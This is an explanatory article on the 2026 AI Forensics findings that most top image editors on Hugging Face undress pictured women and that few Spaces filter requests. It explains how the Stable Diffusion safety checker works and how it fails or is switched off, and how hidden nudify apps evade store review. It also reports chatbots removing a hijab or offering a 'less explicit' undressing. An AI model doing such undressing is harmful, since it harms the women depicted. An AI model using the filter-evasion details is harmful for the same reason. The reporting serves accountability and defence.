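# Non-consensual nude images and Hugging Face's image-editing tools: the AI Forensics findings of July 2026

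## What AI Forensics reported and how Hugging Face hosts AI tools

Hugging Face is a website where people publish AI models, data for training them, and small applications for trying them out. On 28 July 2026, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, reported that most of the leading image-editing models on the site would undress a pictured woman on a plain request, and that almost none of the applications it audited had a filter to prevent this. The report concerns AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. A nudification tool is software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a nude or sexual one, whether or not it is advertised as one. Most of the models in question were described as general image editors, as Matt Burgess noted in WIRED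 the same day.

Claudio Agosti and Marc Faddoul founded AI Forensics, which works from Paris, in 2021. According to its *About us*, the group grew out of Tracking Exposed, a project that Agosti began in 2016 with Italian hacktivists to study the algorithms of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and other large platforms. Faddoul, its director, told Ströbele Romero in *We can have retaliation against us* that the group often uses "adversarial methods", meaning that it scrapes public services for data that the companies do not hand over, and that it takes the results to regulators, sometimes without pay. It had earlier studied the NCII and child abuse images generated by the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. AI Forensics openly aims to shape regulation, so it campaigns as well as doing research. It chose which questions to study and published its findings while the EU was moving to ban nudification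 tools, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

Paul Bouchaud did the research on Hugging Face and wrote it up with Silvia Semenzin in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). All its measurements involve Spaces, small web applications on Hugging Face that let anyone run an AI model in the browser.

- In an audit of code, they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model look for filters in the source code, which turned up in 3% of them.
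- In a test of nine editors, they gave the models behind top-ranked image-editing Spaces one AI-generated picture of a woman and one short instruction to undress her, and seven complied.
- For a week they ran decoy Spaces, which recorded what users asked for and returned an error message every time, and 73% of the 1,081 requests were sexual.

### Where the children come in

Children appear only in the decoy requests. Of the sexual requests users sent there, 6.7% concerned a minor. A working tool that fulfilled them would have produced child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images of minors, including AI-generated ones where the law covers them. None of these requests produced an image. The picture used to test the nine editors showed an adult.

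Much of the press conflated the findings about women with those about children. Puri's article in International Business Times UK, *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* (2026), pairs them in its headline, although the line underneath correctly ties the children to requests. The Verge's *Hugging Face is being used to easily undress women and children* also pairs them in its title, but its opening concerns only women. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color ran an AFP wire story, *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026), with a summary saying that Hugging Face makes it possible to generate nude images even of minors. The least accurate account is an entry labelled "AI generated" in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), which says that the seven compliant tools produced images of minors.

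A US senator repeated the mistake within two days. In a letter of 30 July that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, Senator Margaret Hassan told Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, that people had reportedly used tools on his platform to generate sexual content depicting women and children. She cited WIRED, but Burgess had kept the experiments separate. Hassan also separates them later in the letter, where she goes through the figures one at a time. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* is also accurate.

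A second, less obvious mix-up appears in MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026), which says that almost three quarters of the requests in the biggest Spaces on Hugging Face are sexual. That figure comes from the decoy Spaces. AI Forensics is partly responsible for the confusion, because the summary on its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), introduces the percentages as the result of "investigating the platform's most widely used Hugging Face Spaces and creating our own", without separating the two. Bouchaud and Semenzin built the decoys because nobody had a dataset of real requests to the popular Spaces.

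It is unknown whether the seven editing tools would have undressed a child in a picture, because nobody tested this. The decoys show that some users asked for such pictures.

Bouchaud and Semenzin draw no legal conclusions and do not accuse Hugging Face or any individual creator of a Space of breaking the law. They left out private and gated Spaces, which outsiders cannot open freely. They used language models for part of the sorting, of code in one experiment and of requests in another. They acknowledge that both the models and the people may have misclassified some items, and that Hugging Face's moderation may have changed since the study. They told the company about their findings before publication and included some of its feedback in the text. They say they do not object to pornography or AI-generated sexual content as such.

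The gap in coverage of private Spaces probably matters little to the public risk, since only the owner and invited collaborators can use them. But Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* also describes a paid "protected" setting, which hides the code but lets anyone with the address use the application. An audit based on source code cannot cover protected Spaces, and there is no way to tell whether their developers are more or less careful than others.

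### Harm to the people in the pictures

The victims are overwhelmingly women. Bouchaud and Semenzin cite an analysis of pornographic sites in which women were the subjects of 99% of deepfake videos, though they concede that recent figures are hard to find. Burgess writes that men often use the pictures for blackmail and harassment. Kevin Butler, who studies the forums where people trade nudification tools and know-how, sees a strong link between NCII and domestic violence, according to the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026). That link doesn't show how often abusive partners make the pictures, but it is consistent with the decoy results, in which few requests concerned famous people. Some of the ordinary-looking people in the users' pictures may have been AI-generated, however.

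In recent years, the abuse has become easy to commit. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), which takes the standpoint of adult survivors, reports that nearly 200 nudifying programs were in circulation, alongside free face-swapping models, and that people with no technical skill could get a result within minutes. The trend is similar for children. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child sexual abuse material taken off the internet, report that AI-generated images are still a comparatively small part of what they deal with, but that their volume and severity have risen steeply. They attribute the rise to tools that are easy to find and use, and they quote offenders on the dark web celebrating that ease.

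### What Hugging Face is

Three French entrepreneurs living in New York founded Hugging Face in 2016 and named it after an emoji (Fortune, *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji*, 2026). In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the site.

Most of what users put on Hugging Face is models, datasets and Spaces. A model there is usually open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them. A dataset is a collection of text, pictures or sound for training or testing a model. The site also hosts blog posts, discussion threads and "model cards", which describe models. Bouchaud and Semenzin found user-written pages on the site that compared undressing services by quality and price, which they liken to a shopping guide.

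The reported scale varies by source. The table compares the AI Forensics figures with those in Hugging Face's documentation and in Nvidia's announcement of the purchase.

| | Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026 | Hugging Face's documentation | NVIDIA, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | over 2.9 million | over 2 million | over 3 million |
| Datasets | nearly 1 million | 1.5 million in one place, over 500,000 in another | 500,000 |
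| Spaces | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1 million |
| Community pages | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The model counts roughly agree, allowing for growth. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year statistics, gives 2.96 million public models. The dataset counts don't agree. Nvidia's 500,000 may be old, since it matches the number Hugging Face (2026) gave for 2025, and Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) attributes all of Nvidia's numbers to Hugging Face. The Spaces counts differ by half a million for no obvious reason, though perhaps the lower number leaves out Spaces that no longer run.

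These totals are a poor guide to how much the tools are used. According to the AI Wire's summary, 85.6% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. If use of Spaces is similarly concentrated, a few popular ones matter far more to the spread of NCII than the other million or so, so AI Forensics had a fair reason to start with the most-liked and top-ranked ones.

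### One request, from the browser and back

In an image-editing Space, a visitor uploads a picture and types an instruction, such as to put a beach behind a portrait. The visitor may not need an account. Many Spaces run on a free service that Hugging Face describes in *Spaces ZeroGPU*. Visitors who are not signed in get two minutes a day on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that image models need. Free account holders get five minutes, and paying subscribers get forty.

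When the visitor presses the button, the picture and text go to a program written by the Space author, a user of the site who usually neither works for Hugging Face nor built the model. The program is stored in a repository on the platform, and Hugging Face rebuilds and restarts the Space whenever the author changes the code. The author's code determines what happens next. It can check the text or picture and reject the request, which is called input moderation, or it can pass everything on unchecked.

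Next the program calls the model, which it typically loaded when the Space started. On the free service, Hugging Face assigns the Space a graphics processor for the call and takes it back when the job ends. The standard allotment is half of a large Nvidia card for up to a minute. Anyone with a verified email address and an account older than 30 days can host two such Spaces for free. Authors who want a graphics processor to themselves can rent one from Hugging Face for $0.40 to $23.50 an hour. Spaces can also send ordinary web requests, so an author's code could bypass these processors and forward the portrait to a model on another company's servers.

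The model produces the new picture and returns it to the author's code. This is the second point at which the code can run a check, this time on the picture produced (output moderation), before sending it to the visitor's browser.

Hugging Face is more directly involved in running a Space than in storing a file for others to download. A Space usually generates the image on a processor that Hugging Face supplies, often free of charge. Bouchaud and Semenzin stress this, describing undressing Spaces as "hosted and powered directly by Hugging Face".

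### Who controls what

Hassan asked Delangue to explain the roles of Hugging Face, a Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service provider in preventing misuse. Those roles depend largely on the path a user's request takes.

The user picks the photograph, writes the instruction, and decides whether to keep the result, delete it or send it to someone. The Space author chooses the model, writes the code around it and sets who can see the Space. The author also decides whether to add either kind of moderation. Anyone may copy a public Space, though, and remove the author's filter from the copy.

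Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The company also runs the search and ranking that bring visitors to a Space, supplies the processors, and can take a Space down. Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily check users' requests and the resulting images, but that at present only a Space's developer can add safeguards, and most don't. Hugging Face has reportedly answered that filtering across the whole platform is not technically possible.

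The model developer is first in the chain. It chooses the training images, which largely determine what the model can produce, and it can make the model less likely to produce certain kinds of images. It has little control after it publishes the model's parameters, because other people can modify their copies and upload them again. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of the open-weight models behind non-consensual sexual video, gives rough numbers for the chain: tens of developers, tens of distribution platforms, hundreds of applications, thousands of people who modify the models, and millions of users. A change by one developer or platform can therefore affect many people if it is made before copies spread.

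## How image editors undress a photographed person, and the test of nine of them

The image editors that AI Forensics tested use the same process to undress a person as they do to replace a background, restore an old print or change a haircut. Most current editors are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it.

### From photograph and instruction to altered picture

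The model first turns the photograph and the instruction into numbers. A colour photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds about three million values, which would be slow to process repeatedly, so an encoder network compresses them into a smaller grid that keeps the shapes, textures and colours. A language network converts the instruction so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.

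The central network learns by guessing at noise. During training, developers take a finished picture in its compressed form, $x_0$, and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The value $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so a low $t$ means a light dusting of noise and a high $t$ leaves almost nothing else. The network receives the noisy picture, the original photograph $c_I$ and the instruction $c_T$, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error:

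$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c_I, c_T)\rVert^2$$

Many newer editors estimate a slightly different quantity, but the principle is the same. To make an edit, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at each step, often over a few dozen steps. A decoder then turns the clean result into pixels. The photograph and the instruction both influence every estimate, so the finished picture tends to fit both.

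Image editors preserve faces and poses because of how they are trained. Each training example consists of a picture before an edit, an instruction, and the picture after it. If the instruction asks for a red coat, the person has the same face, pose and surroundings in both pictures, and the network's error grows with every unnecessary change it makes. Over many examples, it learns to copy whatever the instruction doesn't ask it to change. This lets a photographer replace the background of a portrait without altering the person, and it also lets someone make a nude picture in which a woman is still recognisable.

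The model invents a body that fits the pose, the light and the visible skin, based on the bodies in its training pictures. It can't detect what is under the clothing, so the nude part of the image reveals nothing about the real person's body. People who recognise the face may not know this, or may not care.

Leonie Oehmig, who studies deepfake abuse at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told WIRED that many image models have been trained on sexual images from the internet and can produce explicit content unless something stops them. A developer probably doesn't need to include examples of undressing, because a model can combine what it learned about bodies from its general training with what it learned about changing people's clothes from its editing examples.

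Earlier methods required more of the user. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) trace the history of these methods. First came networks that put one person's face on another's body, then inpainting, in which a model fills in a chosen region of a picture, and then small add-on files that teach a model one person's likeness. They note that Adobe sells inpainting as "generative fill" in Photoshop. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, this changed in 2023, when general-purpose models let anyone with an internet connection and a single photo target any woman. Before that, the victims were mostly prominent women.

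### Why commercial services usually refuse

Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse the kind of request that AI Forensics made. A company that runs its own image service can remove sexual pictures from the training data, so that the model draws nudity badly or not at all. It can also train the model, or the chatbot that passes requests to it, to refuse certain instructions, and it can moderate inputs and outputs.

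Those last two checks run on the company's servers, where users can't switch them off. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the parameters without the checks. Cleaning the training data has a more lasting effect because it shapes the parameters, but other people can train the model further on the kind of material that was removed.

The refusals of commercial services are also less firm than they look. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts a small test of popular chatbots that the Guardian published on 1 October 2026. Given an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab, ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot removed the headscarf. Both declined to remove a woman's dress, and ChatGPT's stated reason was that this would expose her body. The xAI chatbot then offered a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear. Gemini at first refused to alter the hijab,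 on the grounds that it could not remove clothing or head coverings without consent, but it uncovered the woman's hair when the reporter asked for a more "western" look.

xAI had a much worse record less than a year earlier. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate that X users were making 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour with its model at the peak, before the company put the function behind a paywall.

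All this makes it hard to compare commercial services with the editors on Hugging Face. When ChatGPT refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Some commercial models might well comply if someone ran them without filters.

### Seven of nine complied

Bouchaud and Semenzin had already found that few Spaces filter anything. They tested the models because, as they acknowledge, the lack of filters would hardly matter if the models behind the Spaces couldn't produce nudity.

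AI Forensics took the list of image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face showed on 25 June 2026 in its default order, "relevance", and identified the models behind the top Spaces. The researchers then tested the models by hand. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid harming a real person, and the same six-word request to show her topless. They worded the request plainly and did not try to get around any safeguard. Seven of the nine models returned an undressed version of the picture.

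None of the nine was presented as a nudification tool, according to WIRED. The result is more worrying because the researchers asked in plain words. It shows what anyone can get from the models by asking, whereas trick phrasing would have shown only what a determined person can get.

The result is harder to judge because Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say how often they ran each model or what the other two did. Those two may have refused, returned the picture unchanged or produced something garbled. The July test also didn't measure how closely the undressed woman resembled the original, although editors of this kind usually preserve a face well. Resemblance matters for whether the output would count as NCII, as Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) point out in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a technical note that AI Forensics published a week later. They suggest comparing the face before and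 after with face-matching software.

### Models or Spaces

Press accounts differ from the report on what AI Forensics tested. Bouchaud and Semenzin write of prompting "the model" and give their result as seven of the top nine models. Engadget wrote that they tested the most popular Spaces, and Stan wrote of the most popular tools. WIRED referred to nine Spaces near the start of its article and to nine open-source models further down. AI Forensics has also blurred the distinction between Spaces and models, as Bouchaud and Faddoul describe the July publication as documenting the prevalence of Spaces that can generate NCII.

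Besides adding a filter, a Space author can allow only certain kinds of edit or add fixed wording to whatever the visitor types. A model that undresses people when someone runs it directly might therefore not do so in a particular Space. The researchers may have reached the models through the Spaces' own web pages, in which case both descriptions are right.

The gap is probably small in practice, because so few of the Spaces in the code audit had filters that most Spaces running one of the seven models would likely pass the request straight through. In August, Bouchaud and Faddoul also ran an automated test directly on Spaces and found "multiple" that could undress an arbitrary person. They don't say how many they found or how many they tried, so the test shows that such Spaces exist but not how common they are.

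"Most popular" is also a loose description. Bouchaud and Semenzin used Hugging Face's relevance ranking for this test, putting "relevant" in quotation marks without explaining what goes into the ranking. In the audit of code they used the number of likes, a more obvious measure of popularity. The advantage of the relevance ranking is that it determines what a visitor sees first on opening the category.

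### How far the number stretches

Seven out of nine is 78%. The figure needs no margin of error as a description of those nine models on that day, because the researchers tested all of them. It is uncertain as an estimate for image editors on Hugging Face in general.

If the nine were a random sample from a large population of editors, a confidence interval would show how far off the 78% might be. The usual textbook formula breaks down with so few cases and gives an upper limit of 105%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

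$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 7/9$ and $n = 9$, this comes to 0.695 ± 0.242, or about 45% to 94%. The lower end is below one half, so these nine cases can't establish that most editors on the site would comply. If exactly half of all editors would undress a woman on request, a random sample of nine would include seven or more of them about 9% of the time.

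Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because the nine were not a random sample. They came from the top of a ranking, where editors may be more capable than the rest or have more careful makers. Some of the nine may also be related, since developers often build on one another's open-weight models. If several were built on the same model, they are closer to one observation than to several. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't discuss which models the nine were built on.

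Someone who wants to undress a classmate tries an editor near the top of the list, and if it doesn't produce the image, they try the next one. They don't pick at random from the whole site, so the general share may not be the most important number.

The test used one picture and one request, and it shows that at least seven of the nine models can undress a photographed person, at least in a picture like the one tested. The two failures prove little, because diffusion models start from fresh random noise each time and may give a different result on the next attempt, or with slightly different wording.

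Whether a phone app complies can depend on what it is asked to show. In an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that scrutinises large technology companies, quoted by 9to5Mac, one iPhone app gave a sensitive-content warning when asked to remove a woman's top, but then complied with a request to show her dancing in a bikini. A bikini is not nudity, but the person in the picture might well consider the result a sexual image made without her consent.

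The test doesn't show how the nine models handle pictures of men, people with different skin tones or well-known faces, or how they respond to requests for images of sexual acts.

### The audit of face-swap apps

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, at Cornell and Georgetown, did a larger and more careful test of a related tool, the face-swap app, which puts a face from one picture on the body in another. The makers of these apps usually advertise them for jokes among friends. The researchers wanted to know whether the apps would also put a clothed person's face on a naked body.

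They searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They excluded 265 of these, for instance because the app had no face-swap function (82 apps), offered only ready-made bodies (50) or was no longer in the store (43). They tested the remaining 155 by hand, paying for a subscription where necessary.

The researchers gave each app four pairs of AI-generated pictures, covering men and women with light and dark skin, because earlier research had found that nudity detectors work unevenly across skin tone and sex. If an app returned only a vague error, they tried again with clothed pictures. If the clothed swap worked, they concluded that the app had blocked the nudity. If it also failed, they set the app aside as broken. A count of failures alone, like the two in the nine-editor test, doesn't distinguish blocked nudity from a broken tool.

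Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) made the nude swap with all four pairs, 30 refused all four, and 16 gave mixed results. In half of the mixed cases, the safeguard failed only on people with dark skin.

The mixed cases also show roughly how much a one-picture test would miss. The table uses the breakdown published by Daffalla and colleagues to count how many of the 155 apps would have looked unsafe if the researchers had used only one of their four pairs.

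| Test pictures | Apps that made the nude swap | Share of 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned woman only | 113 | 73% |
| Dark-skinned woman only | 116 | 75% |
| Light-skinned man only | 115 | 74% |
| Dark-skinned man only | 117 | 75% |
| At least one of the four | 125 | 81% |

Any one pair would have missed 8 to 12 of the 125 apps that failed at least once. If image editors behave similarly, using one picture made the AI Forensics result slightly too low, which is a much smaller problem than testing only nine models.

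In their audit, Daffalla and colleagues also found no significant link between an app's popularity and its safety in either store, though they had expected one in one direction or the other. This is weak evidence that choosing top-ranked editors didn't distort the AI Forensics result much, because phone apps and Hugging Face Spaces have different developers, and different companies decide what to allow.

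On Apple's store 80% of the apps were unsafe, compared with 59% on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that the reason may be Google's rule that apps with generative AI must block prohibited content, since Apple had no such rule at the time. Other differences between the two groups of developers could also explain the gap. Even if the rule helped, most of the Android apps were still unsafe.

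The 70% and the 78% measure different things. In a face swap, the user supplies the naked body, so the app doesn't need to be able to generate nudity, and a simple check on the uploaded picture could stop it. An image editor has to generate the body, and the uploaded picture usually contains no nudity. A check on uploads alone would usually miss this, so the app would also have to check the instruction.

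### Tools sold for undressing

None of the 155 face-swap apps mentioned nudification in its store description. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that many developers advertise on porn sites and social media to people who want nudified images, but keep their store descriptions tame to avoid moderators. It also reports that the unsafe apps had been downloaded almost 60 million times from Google's store, though most of those users may have wanted them only for jokes.

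Purpose-built tools, by contrast, openly advertise that they undress people. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular, easy-to-find nudification websites. Most explicitly offered to undress women rather than people in general. Some features removed only the clothes, while others placed the person in a sexual position. The sites also offered users privacy options and took payment by credit card or cryptocurrency. Gibson and colleagues did not need to measure how many of the sites would comply, because undressing people is the service they sell.

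Another study used an explicit definition. According to Tech Policy Press' *New study examines features and policies for 29 AI undressing apps*, a researcher named Williams started with 101 candidates and kept only apps that seemed to "primarily exist for the creation of NCII". She also dropped apps that were defunct, duplicates or in Russian, and those that didn't require users and subjects to be adults, which left 29. Judging by their makers' advertising, none of the nine editors AI Forensics tested would have met Williams's definition.

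The Tech Transparency Project uses "nudify app" far more broadly. In April 2026 it counted 38 such apps in the two stores, some of which, according to PetaPixel's *Apple and Google Direct Users to AI ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), were not advertised for that purpose. The group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published in October, raises the count to 135. For that study, the group created accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, searched the stores for 14 terms, some as general as "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 apps for each term on AI-generated photos of women. It counted any app that undressed the woman or put her face on a naked body.

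That is a reasonable way to find out what a teenager can get hold of. The group also reports that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. With search terms like these, the list very likely includes large general-purpose editors that people mostly use for ordinary things. The figures therefore show how many people have had a capable app on their phones, but not how many have used one to undress somebody.

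Whether the tool was purpose-built makes no difference to the woman in the picture, but it affects how the abuse can be prevented. App stores and search engines can often identify a purpose-built tool from its name, advertising or sample pictures, and can remove it without inconveniencing anyone else. A general editor has no such identifying features, so the only way to find out what it will do is to test it. Banning it would also take away background replacement and photo restoration, so filtering is more practical.

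### Generators hidden inside ordinary apps

Some developers have exploited this difficulty by disguising purpose-built tools as general ones. On 2 November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of apps for things like pet portraits, language lessons and workout coaching that concealed a deepfake generator. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, the app contacts a server after installation, and the server determines whether the user sees the harmless interface or the generator. The researchers couldn't work out all the conditions, but one trigger seems to be arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms that contains explicit deepfakes.

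The research again came from Bouchaud at AI Forensics, so it isn't independent support for the July findings. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that he examined the code of a Google Play app that offered new hairstyles and outfits. People who installed the app from its ordinary store page got those features, while people who came through certain Meta advertisements could get a web page, loaded inside the app, that made sexual images.

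Gangwar describes the network as over 400 apps and websites "freely available" across Google's and Apple's app stores. 林 says the figure is based on 444 app records, which Bouchaud traced through the settings of related websites, and notes that the apps were not all in the stores at the same time. On 11 September 2026, 27 were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store. More than 84,000 advertisements since January fitted the network's pattern.

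Apple told WIRED that the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later replaced the web content the apps load. Apple removed 19 of them after WIRED sent it the web domains involved. Google had already taken down most of those in its store. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the domains and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

These apps are harder to detect by testing than the editors on Hugging Face. The seven editing models undressed the woman for anyone who asked, so one plain request was enough to expose them. A tester who installs a hidden generator from its store page and makes the same request may see only a pet-portrait tool.

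## The audit of safeguards in the code of Spaces

An editing model that will undress anyone does less harm in a Space whose author has added a filter. Bouchaud and Semenzin looked for such filters in the source code of Spaces, which is public unless the author hides it.

On 25 June 2026, the same day they took their ranking of image editors, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. For the Spaces that output images or video, they had GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, read the code to determine whether the Space author had implemented input or output moderation. They report evidence of output moderation in 3% of these Spaces. None had input moderation.

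The text of the AI Forensics report doesn't give the number of Spaces audited. Senator Hassan's letter to Hugging Face, which the Joint Economic Committee published, puts it at "nearly 500". Her footnote cites the report, but she may have got the number from somewhere else. It is plausible. Fourteen tasks with 100 Spaces each would make 1,400, and many generative tasks produce text, speech or code, so images and video could easily account for about a third. Three per cent of 500 is 15 Spaces, or 12 to 17 allowing for rounding.

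### The filter in the moderated Spaces

Most of those 15 or so Spaces used a ready-made filter, Stable Diffusion's safety checker. In the example code that Bouchaud and Semenzin reproduce, the program passes the visitor's text to the model and checks the finished picture for explicit content. If it detects any, it replaces the picture with a message suggesting that the visitor try another idea.

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that makes pictures from text. Stability AI released it to researchers in August 2022 and to everyone 12 days later. Its developers added the checker to the code only three days before the public release and didn't document it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out what the checker did from the public code.

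The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers, or vectors. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors. The checker converts the finished picture $x$ into a vector $e(x)$ of 768 numbers, called an embedding. It then compares this with 17 stored vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, which come from words and phrases such as "nude" and "explicit content". The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

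$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The program blocks the picture if

$$\cos(e(x), c_i) > \tau_i - a \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the threshold for concept $i$, between 0.18 and 0.22. The adjustment $a$ is normally zero. It rises to 0.01, making the filter stricter, if the picture is close enough to any of three further vectors that stand for depictions of children. For example, a picture that scores 0.185 against "nude" normally passes, because the threshold for that word is 0.19. If the picture also appears to show a child, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the program blocks it.

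The developers published the 17 vectors but not the phrases they represent, and told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit wording. The researchers ran a dictionary through CLIP, looked for matching vectors and recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the checker did not screen for violence or gore.

The checker was also unreliable on nudity. The embedding describes the picture as a whole, so a naked figure in one part of a busy scene has less influence on it. For one such scene, explicit pictures got past the checker about half the time. The checker would probably do better on a typical photograph edited to undress someone, because the person usually fills most of the frame, but Rando and colleagues studied pictures made from text, not edited photographs.

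The checker also blocked harmless pictures. In one test, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts to get a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, though none was explicit. It blocked nothing when the request named Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. Some abstract images also set it off. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) rejected the checker as a research tool because of its "high false positive rate", but considered it suitable for warning users and withholding possibly inappropriate pictures.

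The checker also has no information about whether the person in the picture is real or has agreed to it. Bouchaud and Faddoul accept that flagging nudity is not enough to identify NCII. But a Space for general photo editing can refuse to produce any nudity, so it has little need to distinguish NCII from other nude images.

### What came after the checker

Several later models have no equivalent filter in the software that most conveniently runs them. Diffusers, Hugging Face's free code library for diffusion models, packages each model as a "pipeline" of components. The *Diffusers documentation* lists a safety checker, required by default, in the pipeline for an older variant of Stable Diffusion designed for safer output. For a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, it lists an optional watermark but no checker.

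Two of the more recent pipelines in Hugging Face's documentation have the same five kinds of component. These process the instruction and generate the image, but none of them checks the result. A Space built on either pipeline therefore has no filter unless its author adds one.

Authors could leave the checker out even when it was included by default. A poster in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, noted that version 0.5.1 of the library made it simpler to switch off. The poster asked readers to do so only for experiments and research, and warned that they might breach the model's licence if they did it in demos or anything else open to the public, which would include most Spaces.

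Researchers have worked on alternatives. *DiffGuard* (2024) proposes a tool that checks the user's text instead of the image. This would count as input moderation, which GLM-5.2 found in none of the Spaces. There are also newer image detectors, some of which recognise exposed body parts directly.

### What a reading of the code can miss

The 3% figure is based on the code that Space authors wrote. Some protections don't appear in that code, so the figure doesn't show how many Spaces would give a visitor a nude picture.

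Spaces that forward requests to another company's model may get that company's protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers of protection for Gemini models used this way. Developers can't switch off the layer that covers severe harms such as child exploitation, but they can adjust the other, a set of filters. A Space's author who relies on such a service might reasonably decide that adding another filter is unnecessary. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say how many of the Spaces they audited relied on one.

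The Stable Diffusion checker could also run without being mentioned in the author's code, since older pipelines load it along with the model. GLM-5.2 may have classed such Spaces as unfiltered. They are probably not rare in this sample, because a list of the most-liked Spaces favours older ones, which have had more time to collect likes.

The audit could also count a safeguard that isn't active. One Space on Hugging Face has the checker's comparison code in a separate file. A language model that finds such a file still has to check that the main program uses it and that the author hasn't disabled it elsewhere.

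In their experiment with decoy Spaces, Bouchaud and Semenzin checked some of the language model's classifications by hand. They mention no such check for the code audit and give no error rate. It is still possible to work out how bad the errors would have to be to change the result. Suppose GLM-5.2 recognised a share $s$ of the real filters and wrongly reported a filter in a share $f$ of the Spaces that had none. If it reported filters in a share $q$ of all Spaces, the real share is

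$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With $q = 0.03$, if the model missed half the filters and reported no false ones, the real share would be 6%. For a quarter of the Spaces to have had filters, the model would need to have missed 88% of them. False reports would lower the estimate. If the model recognised 90% of the filters and wrongly reported one in 1% of the other Spaces, the real share would be about 2.2%. Looking for a filter in a short program is not hard for a good language model in 2026, so ordinary misreading probably didn't change the result much.

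The finding that no Spaces moderated their inputs is fairly robust to the same kind of error. If ten Spaces had checked their inputs and GLM-5.2 had an even chance of detecting each check, it would have missed all ten about once in a thousand audits. This assumes the mistakes were independent, though. If the model didn't classify a short list of banned words as moderation, for instance, it would have missed every Space that used one.

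Checking a small sample by hand could have removed much of this doubt. If someone had read the code of 100 randomly chosen Spaces that the model labeled as unfiltered and found no filters, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that the model had missed filters in at most about 3% of that group.

### Spaces that couldn't undress anyone

A more serious limitation is that many of the unfiltered Spaces may have had nothing to filter. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't list the 14 tasks. A Space that enlarges pictures or cuts out backgrounds can't undress anybody, so its author has little reason to check for nudity. A Space that makes pictures only from text may well produce nudity, but usually not of a particular private person, unless someone has trained an add-on file on that person's likeness. Both kinds of Space count towards the 97% without output moderation.

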